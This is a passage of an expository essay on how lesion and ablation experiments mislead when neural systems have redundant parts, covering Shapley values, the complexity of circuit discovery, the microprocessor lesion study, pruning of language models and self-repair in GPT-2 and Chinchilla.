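A researcher who removes one part at a time finds nothing in the OR system, though stimulating either part works every time. In the AND system each removal abolishes the output, and stimulating a single part does nothing. The Shapley values are the same in both because the formula averages the gain from switching A on alone with the loss from removing A alone. In the OR system all of A's credit comes from the gain, in the AND system all of it comes from the loss, and the average hides the difference. The interaction term keeps it. (Some papers give the term the opposite sign.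 Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, subtract what each part contributes while the other is out of action, so their term is negative for redundant parts.)

If any one of m parts can perform a function by itself, each has a Shapley value of 1/m, so when a function has fifty copies, each can look unimportant. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra. The other string players usually cover for one who is missing, so each player has a small Shapley value, but the whole section's values can add up to a large total.

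In some systems, neither removing nor stimulating a single part shows that it matters. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both active, or if C and D are both active. Removing any one part when all four are active changes nothing, and neither does switching on any one part when all four are off, although each part has a Shapley value of ¼. The experimenter has to change the right two parts at once. Removing a pair abolishes the output for four of the six possible pairs, while switching on a pair produces it for only two. *Lost in translation*, an article on causal inference in neuroscience, calls such parts INUS conditions, meaning that each is an insufficient but necessary member of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The article criticizes neuroscientists for asking whether a region is "necessary" or "sufficient", because those terms suit a short chain of causes but fit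 poorly where many factors act jointly.

### Why nobody tests every combination

A full table like the one above needs the output for every subset of parts, and n parts have 2^n subsets. That is 524,288 subsets for 19 parts, about 2.3 quadrillion for 51, and about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 language model. Researchers who study patients also can't choose which combinations of parts are damaged. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies Shapley values to stroke damage in 16 brain regions, which allow 65,536 combinations, but its data include only the combinations that strokes happen to produce.

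Small groups are easier to test exhaustively. GPT-2's heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, few enough to test on a modest set of inputs. Researchers can shorten the search further by ablating one component and looking for others that have become important, or by using some measurement to choose which groups to test. These methods don't help much when a function has ten copies scattered among tens of thousands of neurons.

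In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a cleverer method could succeed where brute force fails. Their problem is to decide, given a multilayer perceptron, an input and a number u, whether some set of at most u neurons gives the same output on that input as the whole network. A second version requires the same output on every possible input. They proved both problems NP-hard, which means that a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the network's size would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

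One of their proofs turns a question about friendships into a question about circuits. Take any group of people and ask whether k of them are all friends with one another, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Build a network with one neuron per person, one per friendship and two more. The weights can be set so that a sufficient circuit of

k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons exists exactly when k mutual friends exist. For four friends the circuit has 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast circuit-finder would therefore find groups of friends fast as well. Adolfi and colleagues also showed, on a further conjecture that most specialists accept, that the difficulty remains when the circuit is small and the network has few inputs and outputs and only small weights. Even an approximate answer is infeasible in general.

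These results hold for every possible method but not for every network, because they concern the worst case, which includes networks built to encode a puzzle about friendships. They leave open whether a network trained on text resembles these. Programs routinely solve large instances of some NP-hard scheduling problems because real timetables are seldom the worst case. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call for theoretical and experimental work on which algorithms are viable in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

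The proofs also concern the smallest circuit, which a researcher may not need. A simple procedure removes each part of the network in turn and puts it back if the output changes. Repeating this until no more parts can be removed takes at most about n² tests for a network of n parts. No single part of the remaining circuit can be removed without changing the output, but a much smaller circuit may exist elsewhere. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for weaker goals of this kind, such as circuits that are only locally minimal.

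However, the simple procedure can miss redundancy. If it tries A first in the OR system, it finds that the output survives, discards A, and then has to keep B. If it starts with B, it keeps A. Either answer is a correct sufficient circuit, but neither shows that a copy exists. To switch the function off, a researcher needs what *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) calls a vital set, which shares at least one neuron with every circuit that can keep the behaviour going while all other neurons are silent. In the OR system, the smallest sufficient circuits are {A} and {B}, and the smallest vital set is {A, B}. In the AND system, the smallest sufficient circuit is {A, B}, and the smallest vital sets are {A} and {B}. Finding a small circuit that produces a behaviour therefore does not guarantee that removing it will stop the behaviour.

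Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for large systems, but sampling gives usable estimates. With a thousand random orders, the standard error of the average is about 3 per cent of the standard deviation between orders, however many parts the system has. The difficulty of computing an exact answer is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a feasible estimate will be.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

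The best-known test on a fully understood machine used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip, treating three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal.

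In their lesion study, they disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each of three games. Of these lesions, 1,565 changed nothing, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Two lesions that each stop a different game, and only that game, meet the formal definition of a double dissociation. The usual interpretation would be that the researchers had found a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor.

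No transistor is specific to one game, because transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If only one of the games happens to need a certain operation before its first frame, a fault in the circuit for that operation will stop only that game. Jonas and Kording call their finding "grossly misleading" and expect it would not hold for other games.

The 1,565 lesions without effect are just as easy to misread. Some of those transistors might have substitutes, but others may not have been used during the start of three games, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. The simulation also lesioned each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, more like a jammed switch than a missing part. A transistor that caused no disruption when stuck on might have caused some if it were stuck off.

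Testing pairs would reveal some of the transistors that can substitute for each other. The 1,565 apparently harmless transistors form about 1.2 million pairs, so testing them all would be slow but possible. Removing larger groups at random would be useless, because 44 per cent of the transistors are individually indispensable to every game, and a random group of ten has a 99.7 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

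Recording did no better than removal. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but they knew from the chip's design that the five shown in their paper had no direct connection with brightness. Another method correctly showed that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for the game Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers, which is obvious from the design.

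The authors thought lesions would have meant more if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also conceded that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they denied that this would amount to understanding. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a fable, makes the same point with a lesion study that succeeds. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects the few whose only fault is in the display, and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. Her conclusion is correct and would help anyone repair a computer, but she still doesn't know how the card turns numbers into a picture.

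In broadly similar machines, localisation therefore works at the scale of the video card but produces nonsense at the scale of the transistor. The lesion method cannot show which scale is right. We know the right scale in these computers because engineers designed the card as a unit with one job.

### Single and combined lesions in a small network

Fakhar and Hilgetag wanted to know how much lesioning several parts at once would improve on Jonas and Kording's method. They studied an artificial network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced it by repeatedly mutating and crossing networks and keeping the best players. The algorithm could add or remove neurons and connections as well as adjust weights. The final network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. It was a mediocre player, averaging 337 points where random moves earn 148 and a human about 1,650, but it played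 well enough for lesions to affect its performance. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the network could not recover from damage by learning.

The experimenters first removed one element at a time. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did no detectable harm, but removing only one of those connections, the one from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion.

The network's wiring explains this. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop keeps it quiet by letting it inhibit itself. Without the loop, input −4 drives neuron 0 until it beats the other actions, and the player stands still and gets shot. If the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 is also removed, nothing drives the neuron and the player carries on normally. The loop is a counterweight, a component that opposes another in the intact network. The second removal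 restores the behaviour lost after the first, as a second lesion does in the Sprague effect in cats.

The arithmetic of the two-part example applies if we simplify the scores to 1 for normal play and 0 for standing still. With L as the loop and E as the exciting connection, v(L, E) = 1, v(E) = 0, v(L) = 1 and v(∅) = 1. Removing the loop lowers the score by 1, while removing the exciting connection or both parts leaves it unchanged, so the interaction term is −1, as in an AND system. But normal play does not depend on the two parts working together, since it also occurs when both are removed. The Shapley values reflect this difference, at ½ for the loop and −½ for the exciting connection.

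Fakhar and Hilgetag's estimates had this pattern. They drew 1,000 random orders of the elements and so tested around 70,000 distinct combinations of lesions. The loop had the highest Shapley value of any connection, and the exciting connection had a large negative one, although removing it alone had made hardly any difference. In a separate analysis of pairs, these two interacted far more strongly than any other pair in the network. That analysis used only 100 orders and an arbitrary cut-off, so the weaker interactions are less certain.

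They conclude that single lesions give biased results and recommend using them more to test hypotheses than to map functions. One of their checks shows how the bias could go unnoticed. The single lesions that most disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity also lowered the score most, but the disturbance was unrelated to the Shapley values. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence if both depend on removing one thing at a time.

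"Biased" is a strong word, however, for single lesions that correctly predicted what would happen if someone removed neuron 0 from the working network. For some purposes that is enough. Shapley values average over versions of the network that are missing about half their parts, and most of these versions will never exist. They also ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron. The paper attributes this ranking to the loop, but removing the neuron removes both the loop and the exciting connection, which by the paper's own account should do no harm. Neither kind of lesion revealed the mechanism. The combined lesions identified the right pair of connections, but the experimenters then had to examine what those connections did.

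### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even if a researcher avoids these errors and finds a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour, other circuits may reproduce it equally well. If a task takes k steps, and each step has two interchangeable parts, the network contains 2^k smallest sufficient circuits, or 1,024 for ten steps. Two researchers could find circuits that share no parts, and both circuits would reproduce the behaviour.

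Méloux and co-authors checked whether something like this happens in practice, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found that several different circuits met the field's usual criteria at once, as did several interpretations of what the parts were doing and several ways of matching an algorithm to the network. This goes further than redundancy, because even with the circuit fixed, the behaviour of its parts could fit more than one description of the computation.

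Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five models from Pythia, a family of real language models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used ACDC, a standard automated method that repeatedly deletes the connection whose removal matters least. They varied only how common the words in the sequence were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the method three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

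The circuits for rare words differed from those for common words and were larger, which would have misled a researcher comparing the diagrams into concluding that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, apparently because some connections are interchangeable and which of them ACDC keeps depends on small accidents.

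These tests could have come out the same way because they were too insensitive to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and answering from memory. In six of these transformers, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and the method then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least at this scale, but it could still miss specialisation inside a single component.

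Most of what the circuits needed was in the shared core, and the arbitrary choices were about what to add to it, so the result is milder than the count of 1,024 might suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only what recurs, which is a sensible precaution. In a pure OR system, however, this would discard both copies if each turned up in half the runs.

### A network built with duplicates

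Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested more directly what happens to duplicates. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, breaks up a network's weights instead of its activity. It splits each table of weights into simple pieces that each read one direction and write to another. An optimisation procedure looks for pieces such that as few as possible are needed for each input, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged. The targeted version does this only for inputs of interest, and puts everything not needed for those inputs into a remainder.

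The pressure to use few pieces is likely to cause trouble with redundancy. If two mechanisms do the same job, one is enough to reproduce the output, and the other can go into the remainder without penalty. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small transformer with two attention layers and trained it to copy a number between 1 and 15. During training they switched off each attention layer with probability 0.4, always leaving at least one on, so that each layer had to learn to copy on its own.

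The last step of the network, which turns logits into probabilities, then behaves like an OR. Suppose each layer alone raises the logit of the right answer by 10 above the other 15 tokens in the vocabulary. With one layer working, the probability of the right answer is

e^10 / (e^10 + 15) ≈ 0.9993,

and with both it is almost exactly 1. Removing one layer costs less than a tenth of a percentage point, while removing both brings the probability down to 1/16. In probabilities the interaction term is about +0.94, close to a perfect OR. In logits the loss is 10 for either layer and 20 for both, and the interaction term is zero. Whether two parts count as redundant thus depends on what the experimenter measures, and a researcher who looks only at probabilities may miss a component that an examination of logits would have found at once.

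The decomposition missed many of the duplicates, as Vigouroux and Sharkey had feared. They detected this with a test based on the logic of the interaction term. If the remainder contains a duplicate of a piece, removing that piece should do little harm in the full network and much more in a stripped-down version that contains only the pieces the method found. Many attention pieces in the toy network behaved this way.

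The test also gave mixed results on language models. It found no sign of missing mechanisms for a narrow task, completing two common lines of Python code, in a transformer with 12 layers. In a smaller transformer, a decomposition of everything used for the web-styling language CSS appeared to have missed some mechanisms. The authors call this evidence preliminary. The test works only when the hidden double compensates almost completely. If removing a piece noticeably damages the full network, the two effects are no longer comparable, so the test misses partial redundancy.

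Finding only one of two identical mechanisms matters little to someone explaining how the network can copy a number, but it is a failure for someone trying to stop the copying or erase a fact, because the untouched mechanism keeps the behaviour going. The toy network shows that a method can overlook half of what produces a behaviour and still pass a demanding check, in which an adversary chooses how much of each unneeded piece to remove. It does not show how common such duplicates are, since its makers trained it to have them.

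### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in

The most obvious objection to the microprocessor study is that a chip is neither a brain nor a trained network. A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, gives a reason why the difference matters. Engineers deliberately keep a computer's layers independent, so that a game's programmer can ignore the transistors and the same program can run on different hardware. Development and learning can only adjust connections across the whole system, a little at a time, according to how well the whole performs, so they can't redesign one layer and leave the others alone. The neuroscientist suspects that this ties the parts more closely to the things the system deals with, so that it makes sense to look in a brain or a language model, but not in a chip, for a unit that corresponds to something in the world.

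In support, the post cites findings from crude methods. Neuroscientists have recorded cells that respond to pictures of one actress and have erased specific memories in animals. Researchers probing language models in the same way have found many units whose activity they can interpret, and manipulating these units has predictable effects.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, and they listed differences including the brain's parallelism and its origin in evolution. But brains also contain modules, as well as rhythms that might work like clock signals, and Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. They argued that if a method fails on a simple machine that can be observed completely, its users should give some reason to expect it to succeed on a brain.

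The blog post offers such an explanation, and it accounts well for the game-specific transistors. A game is a program held in memory, and the processor's job is to run any program, so no part of the chip was devoted to Donkey Kong. A trained network's weights contain both its general machinery and what it has learned about particular tasks, so a part devoted to one task could exist, and selective damage is better evidence for one in a network than it was in the chip. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a language model also follows instructions in its prompt, somewhat as a chip runs a program. A component that copies words for any purpose might be essential to two of the tasks an experimenter tries and irrelevant to a third, and would then look specialised for those two.

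The evidence for the explanation is weaker. In the post, its author calls it a guess and asks whether anyone has made the argument rigorously. A list of successes can't show how often the same methods have given wrong answers, because there is usually no way to check the answers in a brain or a large language model. The author does not claim that these successes fully explain how either system produces its behaviour.

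The objection also doesn't apply to the OR and AND systems, where removing a single part misleads however the system came about. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network had no engineered layers and was selected for its overall performance, yet lesioning neuron 0 was still misleading. Vigouroux and Sharkey's copying network learned by gradual adjustment of its weights, and their method still lost the duplicates. These networks are better stand-ins for a language model than a microprocessor is, but they are tiny, and the experimenters had built into the copying network the redundancy they later looked for.

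## How much redundancy trained networks have

A commenter on *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* compared a trained network to the shortest program that performs its task. Such a program can't contain a removable part, because removing it would leave a shorter program for the same task. If an experimenter can delete parts of a network without hurting its performance, the comparison is wrong, at least taken literally.

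Developers choose a network's number of weights before training, and training changes only their values. If the network has more weights than the task needs, the extra weights might do nothing, duplicate the work of others, or improve the answers to a few rare questions.

### Spare, shared and duplicated parts

Calling a network "compressed" conflates three properties: deleting any part causes some loss, each part serves several functions, and no function has a backup set of parts. A network can easily have one of these properties without the others.

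In the earlier toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Suppose neurons 4, 5 and 6 repeat the same code, so that 4 and 5 also mean "cat", 4 and 6 "chair", and 5 and 6 "bread". Neuron 7 never fires. The next layer outputs a word if either trio signals it.

| Neurons removed | Words lost |
|---|---|
| Any single neuron | None |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | None |
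| 1 and 4 | "cat" and "chair" |
| 1 and 6 | "chair" |

This network has one spare neuron and six neurons that each serve two words, so every word has a backup. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would think all seven were spare. An engineer could delete four of them without losing any words, but removing any of the remaining three would then lose two words. Someone who happened to remove neurons 1 and 6 together might conclude that they were the "chair" neurons, although each also serves another word.

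Interpretability researchers call the sharing of neurons superposition. In its general form, each feature i (something the network represents, such as "cat") has a direction v_i of length 1, and the activity of a layer is x = Σ_i a_i v_i, where a_i is the strength of feature i. A later layer that reads feature j by multiplying x with v_j gets

v_j · x = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j).

The sum on the right is interference from other features. A layer of d neurons can have only d directions at right angles to one another, so some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than neurons. For random directions, the size of v_i · v_j is typically about 1/√d. If k features are present at strength 1, the interference is about √((k − 1)/d), which is small when few features are present. In the toy network, "cat" and "chair" together make neurons 1, 2 and 3 fire, so the next layer wrongly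 detects "bread" as well.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives realistic numbers from Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Geneformer's residual stream has 1,152 dimensions, and the study examined 4,065 features in layer 5, with at most 32 active at a time. If the features' directions were random and 32 were active at equal strength, the interference with each feature would be about 16 per cent of its strength. With all 4,065 active, the interference would be stronger than the feature itself. Kendiukhov chose both the limit of 32 and the size of the dictionary, so the figures show that this much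 crowding can work, but not how many features Geneformer has.

### Deleting neurons

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) applies the lesion method from neuroscience to networks that classify images. The researchers, at DeepMind, deleted neurons singly and in growing groups and measured how much accuracy fell. They describe two results that surprised them.

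In one experiment, deleting "cat neurons", which respond only to images of a single category, did no more harm on the whole than deleting neurons whose activity followed no obvious pattern. So the neurons that are easiest to interpret are not especially likely to be the ones the network depends on. Similarly, in Geneformer, eight of the 20 layer 5 features with the most effects on later layers matched no known biological pathway, about the same proportion as among all the features studied.

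*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) also reports that networks that classify new images well tolerate the deletion of units better than networks that have memorised their training images. The memorising networks had been trained on corrupted labels, so the labels themselves might have explained the difference. To rule this out, the experimenters trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs with uncorrupted labels. The five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. This comparison leaves out the other 190 networks, so it gives little idea of how strong the relationship is.

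The paper's rough explanation is that a network that has found the structure in its data needs less of its capacity than one that stores each answer separately. This fits poorly with the shortest-program comparison. A general rule is a shorter description of the data than a list of answers, so the networks that had compressed the data more were also harder to break. Because the network's size was fixed, a shorter solution left more of its capacity free.

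A network can lose one function completely and still score well on average, so tolerance of deletion does not show that every function has a backup. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with some of the training answers deliberately corrupted. The networks learned to add correctly and also memorised the corrupted answers. The experimenters scored each neuron by how far it had learned the periodic patterns useful for addition, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons one by one. Accuracy on the corrupted examples fell steadily, while accuracy on new sums stayed high. The network needed these neurons for the memorised answers and had no adequate substitute, which a test on new sums alone would have missed.

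The same thing can happen in any test that averages over many functions. If only one question in a thousand depends on a function, losing that function lowers the average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### Removing layers from language models

Each layer of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the rest of the stream for the layers above. In a network without this design, the next layer would receive a kind of input unlike any it received in training. A transformer may therefore keep working without a layer because that layer added little, even if no other layer does the same work.

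Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Removing some early layers of Qwen-2.5-7B or some deep layers of Llama-3.1-8B made little difference. Removing certain other layers sharply lowered scores on school mathematics problems and programming tasks, though the models still summarised text about as well as before.

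Small faults look serious in long solutions, because a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete fifty steps without an error only about 60 per cent of the time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also gave the models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused many errors, so the model had lost some of its ability to calculate. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets in its programs. Both models kept other abilities after these lesions, but they had no adequate backup for the impaired skills.

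To remove many layers at once, engineers often choose those with low Block Influence, defined as

BI = 1 − average of cos(h_in, h_out),

where h_in and h_out are the stream before and after the layer. The measure is small when a layer barely changes the direction of the stream. It can still underrate a layer. If a layer adds a vector one-tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, its Block Influence is only 0.005, yet that vector may contain the answer to the sum.

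Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained it on answers from the intact model. It recovered about 91 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write the answer itself. When they retrained all the remaining weights specifically on school mathematics, it solved at best 51.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 79.3 per cent before the removal. Even the successful recoveries are weak evidence of redundancy in the original network, because retraining can rebuild a lost function, much as a brain can after a lesion.

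Results without retraining are more informative. Lim, Yoo and colleagues cut parts from Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that writes out long chains of reasoning, and tested it on competition mathematics, science questions and programming (*Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, 2026).

| Removed from Qwen3-14B, without retraining | Average over five tests |
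|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% |
| 7 whole layers, chosen by Block Influence | 6.2% |
| As many weights, from the MLPs of 14 layers | 68.3% |
| 9 whole layers, chosen by Block Influence | 0.4% |
| As many weights, from the MLPs of 18 layers | 65.1% |

Removing about 2.3 billion weights from Qwen3-14B's MLPs, as many as seven of its layers contain and roughly a sixth of the model, lowered its average score by only 8.4 points. This makes it hard to see the model as anything like a shortest program. The weights were not entirely spare, since the score fell by nearly 13 points on the science test, compared with about 3 on each of the two programming tests. The same treatment lowered the average scores of two other reasoning models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Magistral-Small, by 8.8 and 12.5 points.

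The removable weights seem to have done little, rather than duplicated what other weights do. Lim and colleagues ranked each MLP neuron by the average squared length of the vector it adds to the stream. The top 38 per cent of neurons accounted for 89 per cent of the total, and the cuts removed the lowest-ranked ones. Cutting attention did much more damage. In a comparison on two of the tests, removing about 1.5 billion weights from the MLPs left an average of 58.8 per cent, while removing as many from attention left 0.7 per cent. But attention has far fewer weights to start with, so it lost a much larger share of them.

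### Joint removals in Geneformer

An experimenter who wants to find backups has to remove parts together. Kendiukhov did this with eight sets of three features in Geneformer, most of them made up of features linked to the same biological process, such as cell division. For each set, the experiment measured how much removing one, two or all three features changed the activity of features in layer 17. If d is that change in units of standard deviation, the ratio of joint to summed effects for three features is

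R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

Across 5,000 measured effects of removing three features together, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 4,703 cases, about equal in 290 and larger in 7. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum averaged 0.59 for triples from the same process, compared with 0.74 for pairs in an earlier experiment. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy that deepens as more features are involved, with no synergy.

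These results are evidence against redundancy, if redundancy means backup. Backups would put the ratio above 1, as in the OR system, while a ratio below 1 is typical of the AND system. Each triple took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so one feature may have fed the next. In a chain of three features, removing any one breaks the chain, and removing the others does no further harm. The ratio would then be 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triples, even without any backups. Kendiukhov found almost no synergy, which means that the experiment found almost no backups among the few features it tested.

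The fall in the ratio from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples isn't clearly a separate finding either. If each feature alone has an effect of 1, a ratio of 0.74 means that the second feature adds 0.48. If the third adds 0.48 times as much as the second, or 0.23, the ratio for triples is (1 + 0.48 + 0.23)/3 = 0.57, close to the observed 0.59.

The study removed the 4,065 features in layer 5 one at a time. All but eight of these removals measurably changed at least one feature in the three later layers it examined. Some of those changes may never reach the model's output.

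### Different circuits for the same task

The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models contain interchangeable parts. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches on words of similar frequency. Yet across the five models, the performance of circuits from one search on another search's test data was within 2 per cent of their performance on their own.

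Removing any one of the 75 circuits nevertheless left the model unable to do the task. Accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases, and in the other six the model got at most one answer in 225 right. If a model had two complete, separate mechanisms for copying, removing one would have left the other working.

The components shared by all of a model's circuits include nearly all the attention heads known to perform this kind of copying. Some of these heads record which token came before each position, and others, called induction heads, use that record to find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed. The circuits differ mainly in how their components connect. Keeping every outgoing connection of the shared components, instead of only the connections common to all the circuits, raised accuracy in the largest model by 85 percentage points. The shared components therefore had many alternative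 outgoing routes, but there was no sign of a second set of components that could do the copying alone.

Larger models may have more of these routes. In the smallest model, 68 to 73 per cent of connections recurred in all three searches, a much higher share than in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in wiring and in how well the models do the task.

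### A search for a backup circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup by removing a circuit and repeating the search that had found it. They studied whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next. For example, "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They tested GPT-2 Small and three models with three or four billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

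The researchers scored each sentence by m, the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They then ran the "flooded" sentence while the connections in a candidate circuit carried their values from the "inspected" sentence, and calculated

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_flooded) / (m_inspected − m_flooded).

A value of 1 means the circuit fully restores the preference for a person, and 0 means it has no effect. For each model, they chose the smallest circuit in their search that reached 0.85. These circuits used less than 2 per cent of the connections in Qwen and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models.

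Disabling only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while no other tested set of 20 brought it below 0.58. After the entire circuit was removed, a new search found nothing with a faithfulness above 0.001. Even when only the top 20 connections were removed, the best remaining circuit scored less than 0.06. These results contrast with the self-repair that researchers have seen after removing single attention heads, and are closer to the commenter's picture of a network in which a small change ruins everything.

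Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong, compact backup. They don't rule out one spread over many connections, or one that would appear only with different sentences or a different measure. The position of the cut also matters, because one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If several later parts could each make the decision but all depended on that connection, removing it would disable them all and hide their redundancy, just as cutting both optic nerves would hide any redundancy in the visual cortex.

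Parts of the models outside the circuits can evidently handle animacy in other settings. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the kind of noun to predict, GPT-2's circuit was right only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the whole model. Whatever GPT-2 uses in those cases did not make up for the loss of the circuit on the original task.

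## Removing single components from language models

Punzo and colleagues found no compact backup for the animacy circuits they removed. GPT-2 small does have backups for another task, completing a sentence with the right name, and researchers have mapped in unusual detail the attention heads it uses for this. When an experimenter ablates the heads that contribute most to the answer, other heads immediately restore nearly all of the lost performance, without retraining. Larger models compensate in a similar way. Researchers call this self-repair, and they disagree about whether spare components take over or opposing components counteract the answer less.

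### How GPT-2 small completes a name

The sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small predicts this name using 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to the other name and copy it to the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model answers correctly only 79.7 per cent of the time.

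Experimenters measure the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found an average margin of 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". They then set the outputs of chosen heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
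| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three main heads reduces the margin by only 11 per cent. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times the damage expected from removing each one singly, and the interaction term between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, positive as in the OR system. Lesions of the two structures that control monkeys' eye movements gave a similar pattern, though only after a period of recovery.

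The 11 heads can't be the whole explanation, because without them the model keeps about half its margin and still gets 71 per cent of the prompts right.

The redundancy is also confined to the last step. Removing the S-inhibition heads causes a drop of 1.31, nearly five times as much as removing the main name movers and about as much as removing all 11 name movers. Main and backup name movers both depend on S-inhibition heads to tell the names apart, so cutting this shared input is a better way to disrupt the behaviour than removing each copy. The backups are clustered in the sense that matters for a network, because they all lie in the last three of the model's 12 layers and read the same name.

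### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer while everything else stays fixed. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the logit of token t is a sum,

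z_t = (1/σ) Σ_l (a_l + m_l) · u_t,

where a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer l, and u_t is the vector that scores token t. Before scoring, the model divides the stream by its overall size, σ. With σ held fixed, each layer's direct effect is simply its term in the sum. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond.

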